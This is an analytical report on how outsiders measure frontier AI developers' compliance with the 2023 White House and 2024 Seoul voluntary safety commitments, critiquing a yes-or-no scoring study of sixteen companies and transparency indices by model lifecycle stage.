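# Measuring whether frontier AI developers keep their voluntary commitments, from research to deployment

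## What frontier AI developers have promised, stage by stage

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, these companies and some smaller or more specialised ones have agreed to several sets of voluntary commitments, which are public promises about their own conduct that no law requires them to make. The commitments include testing new models for dangerous abilities before release, protecting them from theft and telling the public what the tests found. The companies that agree to a set of commitments are called its signatories.

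Two sets of commitments supply much of the material for checking developers' promises. One is a list of eight commitments that the White House obtained under President Joe Biden in 2023. The other is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The G7 countries also issued a code of conduct, and AI companies endorsed a pair of commitments at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 (Fortune, 2026). On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a new White House accord, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) recount in *AISN #83*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter.

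### The five stages of a model's life

Most promises apply at a particular stage of the model lifecycle, which this report divides into five stages. In research and planning, a company decides what to build, studies the risks and writes the rules it intends to follow. In training, large banks of computers adjust the numbers that make up the model until it performs well. These numbers are called the model weights, and copying them is enough to copy the model.

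In the third stage, internal deployment, employees begin to use the model for their own work, often before any public release. At release, the company opens the model to customers or publishes the weights for anyone to download. Next comes use after release, when the public finds the model's flaws and sometimes abuses it, while the company monitors for problems and fixes them.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an expert survey chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, divides safeguards differently, into training, deployment and post-deployment monitoring. It has no separate heading for internal use, although companies treat that as a separate step. Anthropic, for example, says it typically tests a model with employees only, then gives selected customers early access, then gradually makes the model generally available.

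### The White House commitments of 2023

*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the fact sheet of 21 July 2023 held in the policy archive AGORA, lists the first seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. On 12 September the White House (2023) announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen, based on Reuters' count of fifteen other firms.

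The July text is the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). In plain words, the companies agreed to:

1. test models by red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts deliberately try to draw out harmful behaviour;
2. work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments;
3. protect the weights of unreleased models against hackers and disloyal insiders;
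4. encourage outsiders to find and report flaws, for instance by paying bounties;
5. build watermarks or other marks of origin into AI-made sound and images;
6. report publicly on what their models can do, where they fail and which uses suit them;
7. give priority to research on societal risks such as discrimination and loss of privacy;
8. build AI that helps with large problems such as climate change and cancer.

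The paragraph of detail under each heading is often more useful to a checker than the heading itself. Under the third commitment, a company limits access to the weights to people whose jobs require it and runs a programme to detect insider threats. The fifth exempts content that is easy to tell from reality and the default voices of AI assistants. Under the sixth, a company's report on a new model should include the safety evaluations, the significant limitations, the effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing.

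Where a commitment mentions particular models, the July text applies it only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", and gives GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the commitments cover practically every later flagship model. If it refers to the day of each release, they cover only a model that beats all its rivals, and a company in fourth place could release models for years without being required to red-team them or publish a report.

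For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* instead covers any model more powerful than the most advanced one the same company has produced. This brings in companies that trail the leaders, but it leaves out a small, cheap model released after a company's flagship, however many people use it. The September text is also more qualified. Signatories promised to look at the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to share information in ways consistent with privacy law and their contracts.

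Otherwise the promises hardly varied from company to company. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen signatories and found this uniformity a weakness. The pledge to guard model weights made little sense for some signatories because they largely do not develop models.

The companies set no end date for the commitments, which they intended to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". The White House called them "an important bridge to government action". A later administration rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, but Wang and colleagues point out that nobody undid the commitments.

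The status of the eight 2023 commitments has been unclear since. In early 2025 the watchdog group The Midas Project noticed that Anthropic had deleted several of them from its website, as OODA Loop reported in *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website*. Jack Clark, a co-founder, replied that Anthropic still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). Anthropic now has a page, last updated in July 2026, that matches its practices to its promises. The labels beside the practices include the Seoul commitments and the G7 code, among others, but not the 2023 commitments. The page also describes a compliance framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 for SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI. The 2023 wording does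 not specify whether a state law can cover "substantially the same issues" as a promise made to the federal government.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The second text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), came out of a summit of governments and companies. AGORA's copy lists sixteen signatories. Nine had already signed at the White House: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, IBM, Cohere and Inflection AI. The seven newcomers were xAI from the United States, Zhipu.ai from China, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates.

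The signatories agreed to three outcomes and eight numbered promises. The first five promises fall under Outcome 1, which is that companies identify, assess and manage risks effectively. A signatory will assess the risks of its models across the lifecycle (I). It will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how it chose them and give examples (II). It will explain which safeguards will keep risks below those thresholds (III) and what it will do if a model reaches one (IV). The fourth promise contains the strongest wording in either text, that "in the extreme" a company will not develop or deploy a model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold. A signatory will also keep investing in its ability to do all of this (V).

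Under Outcome 2, accountability, signatories promise to keep the first five promises and to assign people and resources to doing so (VI). Under Outcome 3, transparency, they promise to inform the public about how they are implementing the promises, with exceptions for dangerous or commercially sensitive information (VII), and to explain what part outsiders play in assessing the risks, each company's policy and its adherence to that policy (VIII).

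Each company was to demonstrate all this by publishing a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's policy for identifying, assessing and reducing severe risks from its models. The signatories also affirmed a list of existing best practices that repeats the eight White House commitments nearly item by item.

Two features of the text affect how compliance can be measured. First, it covers models that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced ones, so it applies to a company that only matches the leaders. The White House wording of July 2023 does not clearly cover such a company. Second, the signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain the change in public, so a company can rewrite its own policy without breaking its promise.

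The UK government (2024) added further organisations to its official page for the commitments on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, counts four later signatories in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which brings the total to twenty. Its running index of developers' published policies, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists the four as 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia.

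About a month after the deadline, twelve of the twenty had a framework on METR's list. Six had none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two were hard to classify, because IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without writing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR's list showed no change for any of the twenty in December 2025.

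### The promises by stage

Neither text is organized by the five stages, so assigning the promises to stages takes some judgement. The table places each promise at the stage where a company would have to act on it. Arabic numerals refer to the White House commitments and Roman numerals to the Seoul promises. The table does not repeat the best practices that the Seoul signatories took over from the White House list.

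| Stage | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | Pursue research on AI safety (1) and societal risks (7); work on large public problems (8) | Set risk thresholds (II); choose safeguards (III); plan for a breach (IV); improve methods (V) |
| Training | Protect the weights as they come into being (3) | Assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate" (I); halt development if safeguards fall short (IV) |
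| Internal deployment | Restrict access to weights; detect insider threats (3) | Secure unreleased weights (III) |
| Release | Red-team major public releases (1); mark AI-made sound and images (5); publish a report on the model (6) | Assess risks before deployment (I); withhold the model if safeguards fall short (IV) |
| Use after release | Encourage reports of flaws (4); offer tools that recognise the company's own AI-made content (5) | Monitor whether safeguards remain adequate (V) |
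| Every stage | Share information on risks (2) | Assign roles and resources (VI); inform the public (VII); explain the part outsiders play (VIII) |

The White House promises are most numerous and specific at the release stage. Wang and colleagues broke the eight commitments into thirty questions, of which seven concern public reporting and only three concern the security of model weights. None of the questions covers how a company trains a model or what its employees may use it for before public release, because the commitments address neither subject.

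Internal deployment is the stage the commitments cover least. Both texts address it only as a matter of who can access the model weights and whether someone might steal them. The White House red-teaming promise concerns "major public releases", so it doesn't cover a powerful model that a company keeps for its own staff. The Seoul signatories promised to assess a model before "deploying" it, which might include giving it to employees, but the text doesn't define the word. Anthropic's own usage, in which employee testing is the first deployment phase, supports the wider reading, but another company could just as easily take deployment to mean release to customers.

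The written promises cover training a little better, through Seoul's first and fourth commitments, though a qualifier in the first weakens it considerably. For the period after release, companies have promised to listen to outsiders who find flaws and to monitor their safeguards. They have not promised in either text to publish incidents or to retest a model after updating it.

### Wording that resists measurement

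A few of the promises are easy to check, such as having a bug bounty programme that covers the company's AI systems. Others are worded so vaguely that an outsider can check very little.

The Seoul promises, for example, use "as appropriate" four times, to qualify commitments on risk assessment around training, the use of outside evaluations, government input on thresholds and the sharing of confidential details with governments. In each case the company decides what is appropriate. A developer that did no risk assessment during training could say that none was called for, and a critic would have no agreed standard for proving otherwise.

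Both texts use the phrase "work toward information sharing", which promises effort but doesn't specify how much, so one meeting a year might satisfy it. The sharing is also mostly private, so outsiders see only what participants choose to announce. The meaning of "sharing" is disputed too. Meta claimed to have met this commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues gave credit only for information that went beyond public disclosure.

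Seoul's seventh promise includes an exception: a company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". Only the company has seen the information needed to make that judgment, so an outsider who finds a gap in the public record cannot tell whether the exception justifies it or the company simply found it convenient.

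### Why outsiders do the measuring

Neither text sets a penalty for breaking a commitment or appoints anyone to check for breaches. On the day of the first signing, AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023) noted that some of the commitments called for third-party oversight without detailing who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. A year later, when Apple signed, Tech Brew's *Apple is the latest tech giant to sign onto White House's AI commitments* (2024) still reported expert scepticism about the pledges' "lack of teeth". The Seoul text leaves accountability mostly to each company's internal governance, and signatories need only explain how, "if at all", outsiders are involved.

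The governments involved did not present voluntary promises as enough. The White House described its commitments as a first step toward binding obligations and wrote that managing the risks would require new laws, oversight and enforcement. Bengio welcomed the Seoul signing, especially the promise to halt models that present extreme risks, but told Computer Weekly (*AI Seoul Summit*) that other regulatory measures would have to accompany it.

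The case for voluntary commitments in the meantime, as Wang and colleagues set it out, is that companies can try different ways of meeting a goal, optimise for something other than legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different legal systems. But a company could also sign, change nothing and still get credit. Without an official inspector, the only way to find out is for researchers, journalists and campaigners to compare the promise with whatever evidence they can get.

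At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's AI Safety Institute test their models before release. By late April 2024, before the Seoul summit, three of the four had yet to provide that access, according to a Politico report that Computer Weekly cited.

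## Turning a promise into a yes-or-no indicator

To hold every company to the same standard, researchers first rewrite a promise as indicators. An indicator is a specific question about a company that can be answered from evidence and represents part of a commitment. "Does the company protect its model weights?" is too broad, because two careful people could read the same documents and disagree. "Does the company limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it?" is better, but it still needs a rubric, a set of written rules for scoring the evidence. For example, a rubric specifies whether a general statement about access to company servers counts as a statement about weights.

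Some rubrics also need a definition of a promise. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes in developers' safety frameworks, counts a sentence as a commitment if the company is its subject and it contains a verb from a set list. The list includes "will", "must" and "intend", but also "may", "could" and "consider", so "we may consider outside testing" would qualify. Under the scoring rules in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), "we may consider" scores lower than "we will". The first rule suits a study of how wording changes and the second suits grading, but readers need to know which one the researchers used.

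### Policies, processes and results

An indicator can measure whether a policy exists, whether a company carries out a process, or whether it achieves a result. For the promise to protect model weights, a policy indicator would be whether the company has a written rule restricting access to them. A process indicator would be whether it runs a programme to detect disloyal insiders. A result indicator would be whether anyone has copied the weights without permission.

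Policies are the easiest to check because they are documents, and many companies publish them. To check a process, a researcher needs some account of what people at the company did. Results matter most and are the hardest to see, because even the victim of a theft can fail to notice it. They also depend partly on luck, since a company with poor security would pass if nobody had attacked it.

Nearly all of the thirty indicators that Wang and colleagues wrote for the White House commitments concern processes or published documents, and none measures a result in this sense. Even for "advance privacy" and "protect children", whose names suggest results, a company earned the points through activities such as working with child safety organisations.

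Even the process indicators were often scored from documents. Anthropic earned the point for an insider-threat programme because its safety framework indicates that it has one. Meta got no point because it had only stated an intention to set one up. The distinction is sensible, but nobody outside either company saw a programme in operation.

### How Wang and colleagues scored sixteen companies

Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford modelled their study on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier project that scores developers on how much they disclose.

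Each commitment became two to seven indicators, each matched to a verbatim excerpt from the White House text. This stops researchers from adding their own demands to the questions, though they could still add them when judging the answers.

The text doesn't say how much is enough, so the four researchers also had to write criteria for each indicator. They wrote these as they went along and revised them when two scorers disagreed. Criteria developed this way can drift to fit the cases being scored. *Silent Revision* froze its codebook on 3 September 2026, and its second coders applied only that version, although the first pass had used an earlier one.

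When an indicator concerned a particular model, Wang and colleagues scored the company's flagship as of 31 December 2024. They used o1 for OpenAI, the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet for Anthropic, Llama 3.3 for Meta and Phi-4 for Microsoft. For Palantir and Scale AI, they used software products, AIP and Donovan, instead of models.

The team searched for evidence on all 480 pairings of the sixteen companies and thirty indicators. They first collected blog posts, technical reports, policies and model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. For each pairing, they then asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator, and read the documents it linked to. They accepted only what a company had deliberately disclosed about itself, which ruled out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. The cut-off for evidence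 was 31 December 2024, but many web pages in the reference list were accessed in May 2025, so a few may have changed in between.

A company got 1 point for an indicator if the search found public documents from the company that were sufficient to show it had done what the excerpt describes. It got 0 if the documents were insufficient or the search found none. A company's overall score is the percentage of the thirty points it earned, so each indicator is worth 3.3 percentage points.

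Wang and colleagues give three reasons for scoring yes or no. Small questions can be decided one at a time, narrow criteria leave less room for personal judgment, and a scorer has to set only one threshold. They concede that the approach is "potentially reductive". It cannot distinguish a company that barely qualifies from one that does far more than it promised.

Two of the researchers scored all 480 pairs independently, recording a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, even though both had helped design the test, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The paper calls this "substantial agreement", which is generous, because two people awarding points at random to about half the pairs would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.5 if both scorers awarded points at roughly the final rate: (0.756 −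 0.502) ÷ (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.51. Statisticians usually call that moderate. The researchers attribute the disagreements to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in company documents, and both explanations are plausible.

### The seventh commitment, worked through

The heading of the seventh commitment, on societal risks, names bias, discrimination and privacy. In the sentence below it, companies "commit generally" to five things: empowering trust and safety teams (the staff who handle abuse of a product), advancing AI safety research, advancing privacy, protecting children, and managing the risks of AI proactively. Wang and colleagues turned the first four into indicators.

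| Indicator | What earned the point | Companies with the point | A company that earned it | A company that did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | A named team with the resources or authority to act on risks | 2 of 16 | Google: the team carries out reviews before launch | OpenAI: a safety committee, but no mention of a trust and safety team |
| Advance AI safety research | Research, or tools for safeguards and safety tests | 12 of 16 | Apple: a number of published papers | Adobe: research on fairness only |
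| Advance privacy | Work on privacy risks in model outputs or stored user data | 10 of 16 | Salesforce: software that reduces personal data in prompts | Anthropic: no evidence found |
| Protect children | Partnerships or tools against child sexual exploitation; funding research is not enough | 11 of 16 | Meta: partnerships with two child safety organisations | IBM: no evidence found |

Google was the only company to earn all four points. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce earned three, and Anthropic and Apple earned two. A yes-or-no score doesn't show how much work a company has done. Anthropic and Apple each got one point for research, although Anthropic was founded around safety research and describes several lines of it, while Apple had published some papers.

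Splitting the sentence into indicators also lost part of the promise. The fifth item, managing risks proactively, has no indicator of its own, and neither does research on bias and discrimination, although the heading names it. Adobe had published research on bias and discrimination but received no credit for it, because the researchers doing the scoring did not count fairness work as AI safety research. Their decision is defensible given the wording of the sentence they were scoring, but it seems wrong given the commitment as a whole.

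The point for trust and safety teams depended heavily on how a company organised its staff. Microsoft's responsible AI council and Cohere's Responsibility Council did not count. Inflection earned the point because its safety team had the authority to block malicious users. A company could have many people doing trust and safety work under another name and still score zero.

### The results

The latest published version of the study, by Wang and colleagues, appeared in October 2025 in the proceedings of the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. OpenAI scored highest, with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Apple scored lowest, with 13.3% (four points), but it had signed only five months before the cut-off, while every other company had signed at least fifteen months before.

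The average in that version is 53.3%, or 256 of 480 possible points. It is 54% in that version's abstract, and still 52% in the abstract on the conference's web page and in the preprint, which the team first posted in August 2025 and revised in September. These differences in the average hardly matter, but individual scores are less stable. Microsoft ties with OpenAI at 83.3% in the preprint's text, but Microsoft's score is three indicators lower in the preprint's score table and in the text of the proceedings. Gaps of one or two indicators are therefore too small to rank companies by.

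The averages by commitment come from the score table in the longer preprint, which the proceedings leave out.

| Commitment | Indicators | Average score | Indicator that the fewest companies earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | 3 | 35% | Tests for every risk the text lists (2 companies) |
| 2. Information sharing | 4 | 53% | Sharing with government (2) |
| 3. Model weight security | 3 | 23% | Insider threat programme (2, one of them by default) |
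| 4. Outside reports of flaws | 2 | 34% | A bounty, contest or prize for flaws in AI (4) |
| 5. Marks on AI-made content | 4 | 92% | Marks on audio (14, nine of them by default) |
| 6. Public reporting | 7 | 64% | Safety evaluations; results of adversarial tests (5 each) |
| 7. Research on societal risks | 4 | 55% | Empowered trust and safety team (2) |
| 8. Large public problems | 3 | 35% | Helping citizens understand AI (0) |

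Companies did best where publicity benefits them. All sixteen described what their models can do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five published safety evaluations that met the criteria. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a federal testing body, examine their models.

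The abstract highlights an average score of 17% for model weight security, with eleven of the sixteen companies at zero, but the body of the proceedings version gives an average of 22.9%. The difference is due to Palantir, which has all three points in the score table by default, on the grounds that it is not a frontier developer. This raises the average from 16.7% to 22.9% and leaves ten companies at zero. No company that builds models earned full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft came closest, with two points out of three.

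The first seven signatories averaged 69.0%, and the eight that followed in September 2023 averaged 44.6%. The researchers doubt that the first group did better only because it had slightly more time, and suggest that the promises suited those companies' businesses better. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for safety work, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten signatories.

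The two patterns are nearly the same, because all six Forum members were among the first seven signatories. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the average of the later group, so signing early seems to add little once membership is taken into account, although a single company is weak evidence. Membership also raised scores directly, because it was the evidence for two of the information-sharing indicators. Leaving those two out narrows the gap between members and the rest only from 33.7 percentage points to 30.5. Most of the gap must come from something else, perhaps that the members have the largest AI businesses and the most to report.

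### What a zero means

The method's most debatable rule is that a company scores the same for breaking a promise as for saying nothing about it. Wang and colleagues published a reason for every score, and for roughly half of the 225 or so zeros, the reason amounts to "no relevant evidence found". In the rest, the researchers found some evidence but judged it inadequate. Salesforce, for example, reported nineteen internal red-teaming exercises but received no credit for them because it had not stated whether they covered misuse, societal risks and national security.

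The rule is plainly right for one commitment, the sixth, which is itself a promise to publish. A company that released no results of adversarial testing broke that promise, and an outsider can establish this without inside information. Eleven of the sixteen companies fell short on that indicator. Some, including Amazon, Google and Meta, described their methods but left out the results.

None of the other seven commitments contains a promise to publish evidence. The researchers acknowledge that a company may have kept its word without disclosing it, possibly for good reasons such as security or agreements with third parties. They argue that their rule is justified because the promises were public and prominent and the companies have spoken in favour of transparency. They add that the rule is fair because companies control their scores by deciding what to publish.

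These arguments justify scoring companies on disclosure, but not treating the score as a measure of conduct. The last argument is a reason against treating it that way, because if a company can raise its score by writing a web page, the score depends partly on its communications staff. The paper's title, a question about whether companies "make good" on their commitments, overstates what the method can measure.

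The researchers have a better argument on model weights. Each of the three security indicators was met by at least one company that builds models, so it must be possible to disclose something without too much risk. This is persuasive up to a point, since announcing that an insider threat programme exists gives a thief very little help. But the announcement is also very little evidence that the programme works, and companies have the most reason to withhold the details that would show whether it does.

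The scores may be too high as well as too low, so it is unsafe to treat them as a minimum. Wang and colleagues took companies' descriptions of themselves as evidence and could not check whether they were true.

One remedy is to ask the companies. For an article on the first anniversary of the commitments, a reporter at MIT Technology Review questioned the first seven signatories, and all but Inflection answered. The Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute at New York University, published a December 2024 email in which it asked Amazon for a statement on its progress and gave it about four weeks to reply. To assess a separate accord on AI and elections, the Brennan Center used companies' answers to a senator's letter, a call for updates for the accord's website, and its own request.

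Asking a company directly gives it a chance to mention work it never thought to publish. Silence also becomes a choice, because the company has declined to answer a direct question. But the evidence is then whatever the company decides to write back, with even less documentation behind it than a technical report has.

An easier remedy would be to add a third label, so that scorers mark each pair as met, not met or no evidence found. Readers could then decide how to treat the last group. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does something similar, reserving 0% for a criterion that a company never mentions and giving 10% for a bare acknowledgement. But it grades the written frameworks themselves, where an omission is a fault.

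### What earns a point

Under a yes-or-no rule, a single document can be enough to earn the point. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge of 2023. They had promised to involve outside experts in testing for "all major public releases" within the commitment's scope. But the models on which Cohere, Nvidia and Stability AI were scored (Command R+, Nemotron-4 340B and Stable Diffusion 3.5, respectively) came out in 2024, after the event. Salesforce reported two external exercises of its own but got no point because it had described them in too little detail.

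Standards also varied from company to company. To earn the point for reporting limitations, a company had to document limitations specific to its model. Cohere earned it by listing the languages its model supports. OpenAI's report on o1 discussed several safety problems, but OpenAI got a zero because its description of limitations was not "comprehensive", a word the criterion does not use. Google earned the point for restricting access to weights by describing its access controls in general terms, while Anthropic and Cohere did not because their descriptions did not deal specifically with weights.

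Elsewhere the rubric was stricter than the promise. None of the sixteen companies earned the point for helping citizens understand AI, partly because an initiative had to be sustained and had to cover the technology's nature, capabilities, limitations and impact. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a $2 million fund for AI education, but it did not count because its stated purpose was to improve understanding of what AI can do. The zeros may therefore reflect the strictness of the criterion as much as what the companies did.

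For the vaguest promises, Wang and colleagues looked for the minimum they could defend as public accountability. They gave credit for a constructive step even when the company also did something that worked against the promise. Meta's partnerships earned it the point for protecting children, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The researchers conclude that promises this vague may not be meaningful. Their approach is consistent, and weighing all of a company's conduct toward children would have been a separate research project. But a reader who sees a 1 next to "Protect children" will probably assume the company did more than form partnerships.

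The result of an outside check can depend heavily on how the assessor reads one promise. A year after the first signing, Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* drew on the work of Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies. He said OpenAI's bug bounty programme excluded problems with its models, contrary to its commitment. Wang and colleagues, however, gave OpenAI both points for bounties and recorded that the programme had been expanded to include model issues, citing a source from 2023. These findings contradict each other if they describe the programme at the same date.

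Stein-Perlman also thought that Google, Microsoft and Meta technically met the commitment, even though their bounties excluded jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safety rules. He told Transformer the wording was so loose that a bounty excluding many model problems "arguably complies". Wang and colleagues likewise gave all three companies the point for including AI in their existing programmes. Both assessments faulted Microsoft and Meta on a more precise promise. The White House text lists self-replication, a model's capacity to copy itself, as a risk to test for. Transformer reported that neither company appeared to test for it, and Wang and colleagues gave both a zero for coverage of the listed risks. Meta replied that it tests for autonomous cyber abilities, which could be a precursor.

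A point also does not show that the promise changed anything. Two of Meta's points rest on pages from 2022, and one of Salesforce's on a page from 2019, before the commitments existed. Wang and colleagues recommend that signatories publish a report six months after signing, partly to show which actions they would not have taken otherwise. Without a record of each company's practices on the day it signed, readers cannot tell whether a company that scored 83% changed a great deal or carried on as before.

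### Promises that do not fit the company

All signatories made the same promises, so some promises did not apply to every company. Wang and colleagues awarded points by default in the worst mismatches. Eight companies, including Anthropic, IBM and Nvidia, each received all four watermarking points because their flagship models do not generate images or audio. Amazon received one default point for audio watermarking, and Palantir received three for weight security.

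That makes 36 default points, or one in seven of all the points awarded. They explain much of the 92% average for marks on AI-made content; among the cases where the promise applied, the average is 84%. Dropping the inapplicable pairs would be cleaner than counting them as successes. The overall average would then fall from 53.3% to 49.5%, and Palantir's score from 47% to 30%, since half of its fourteen points came by default. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had no default points and would stay where they are. (The text of the proceedings lists Palantir at 36.7%, without the default points for weights, but the published average includes them.)

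The defaults are also uneven. Scale AI, which like Palantir was scored on a software product, got three zeros for weight security. Stability AI also got three, although it publishes its weights for anyone to download. The promise covers "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a company that publishes its weights has something to guard before release and much less afterwards. Stability AI's zero looks the same as Apple's, so the scores don't show this difference.

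Wang and colleagues trace the problem to the commitments and recommend writing promises for particular companies or for particular roles in the AI supply chain. As a precedent, they cite the commitments against image-based sexual abuse that the White House obtained in September 2024, which gave Meta and Microsoft different obligations to match the platforms they run. This seems the right fix, because a scorer can mark a promise as inapplicable but cannot work out what promise would have fit better.

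### The age of the scores

These numbers describe the companies at the end of 2024. The companies have since replaced their flagship models several times and rewritten many of the policies that earned or lost them points, so the 83% figure for OpenAI does not measure its current compliance.

Wang and colleagues released their search scripts, sources and reasons for their scores under an open licence, so another team could repeat the exercise with modest effort, though nobody appears to have published a repeat. The nearest later exercise is an index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and a questionnaire. The index covers different questions and includes companies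 that never signed the White House commitments, so its grades cannot update the 2024 scores. Its designers also had to deal with silence from companies, as Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not return the questionnaire.

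## What can be observed at each stage of a model's life

AI companies publish most of their documents about a model around the time they release it. Outsiders learn much less about the months before, when the company plans, trains and tests the model, or about how people use it afterwards. A promise that applies at release is therefore easier to check than one that applies earlier or later.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures how much thirteen developers disclose about their flagship models, from the data used to build them to the effects of their use. The developers range from OpenAI and Google to Writer, a smaller company that sells to businesses. Each of the 100 indicators is a yes-or-no question about disclosure, so a company earns a point for describing a practice, whether or not the practice is good.

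### Research and planning

The main commitment at this stage is the Seoul signatories' promise to set thresholds, the levels of risk they would refuse to tolerate. A workable indicator is whether a company has published such thresholds. Wan and colleagues credited seven of the thirteen developers with doing so. Those not credited included Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI.

The answer to even this simple question depends on definitions. xAI got no point, although METR's list of published safety frameworks already included one from xAI. IBM got the point without having a framework for severe risks. Both results can be right, because a framework can lack a usable threshold and the index accepts thresholds for any kind of risk. To check the Seoul promise, an assessor needs to ask more narrowly whether the company names, for at least one severe risk, a capability at which it would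 stop.

The signatories also promised to assign people and resources to the work. A second indicator is whether a company discloses how it organises the teams that build and release its flagship model. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer disclosed this.

Outsiders can't see a company's deliberations. They see the thresholds it adopted, but not the stricter ones it rejected, the projects it dropped, or the budget its safety staff requested and didn't get.

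### Training

The Seoul signatories promised to assess risks before and during training "as appropriate", and to be open with the public about how they do it. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, works out what that openness could include. He lists eight things a company could share before a large training run begins:

- the expected start and end dates;
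- the expected compute, meaning the total number of calculations;
- a description of the training data, such as whether it includes biological sequences;
- the expected capability of the model, and whether that comes near a threshold;
- how the company will monitor progress and risks during the run;
- the location, owner, power source and size of the computing cluster;
- the physical, personnel and cyber security measures;
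- the inside and outside teams that will test the model, with their resources and the number of weeks they will have.

Outsiders could check the dates, compute, data and expected capability against one another. Scaling laws, which link a model's performance to the compute and data used to train it, predict roughly how these figures should relate. If a company announced an enormous training run but a modest model, people would have reason to ask questions. This check is less precise than it used to be, because developers now get more of a model's ability from reinforcement learning and from letting the model compute for longer before it answers.

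An advance statement would also give assessors a baseline, which they lacked for the White House commitments. If a company says before training that outside testers will have eight weeks with the model, anyone can ask later whether the testers got that long.

Belfield thinks that who should receive information depends on what it is. He sees little reason to hide the names of testers, which companies tend to publish in their model cards anyway. If publishing a cluster's location would help attackers, he would share it only with trusted parties such as the home government, though he notes that satellite images can already reveal the gas turbines beside a data centre.

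Competitors could infer a company's costs and launch plans from dates, compute, data and expected capability. These are the most useful items, but Belfield does not settle whether to disclose them, saying only that commercial harm and public benefit "must be weighed against one another".

He expects the paperwork to be a small burden, since a company planning a run already has the information. He is probably right, but companies have stronger reasons to withhold it. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their data, and that companies may see their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage.

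Most developers do not disclose details of their training data and compute, even after release. Only IBM and Writer published the compute used in the final training run. The thirteen companies averaged 15% on disclosing properties of the training data, such as its size and languages. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points for inputs to the model. Developers disclose the least about compute for the models that the research group Epoch estimates used the most.

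Published compute is an easy indicator to score, but it says little about whether the company assessed any risks. A better one is whether the model card states when during training the company tested for dangerous capabilities, and how. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three common methods:

- A relative assessment compares the new model with an older one that the developer has already judged safe enough.
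- A bottleneck assessment tests for a particular skill that experts think would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique.
- A threat simulation has people attempt a large part of an attack scenario, with and without the model, and measures how much the model helps.

The methods differ greatly in cost and in the strength of the evidence they produce, so "we tested during training" could describe anything from a quick benchmark to a months-long study. A benchmark may also reveal little about a model that has not finished training. The Forum presents its report as a view of the whole field, so the report isn't evidence that any particular member uses a given method.

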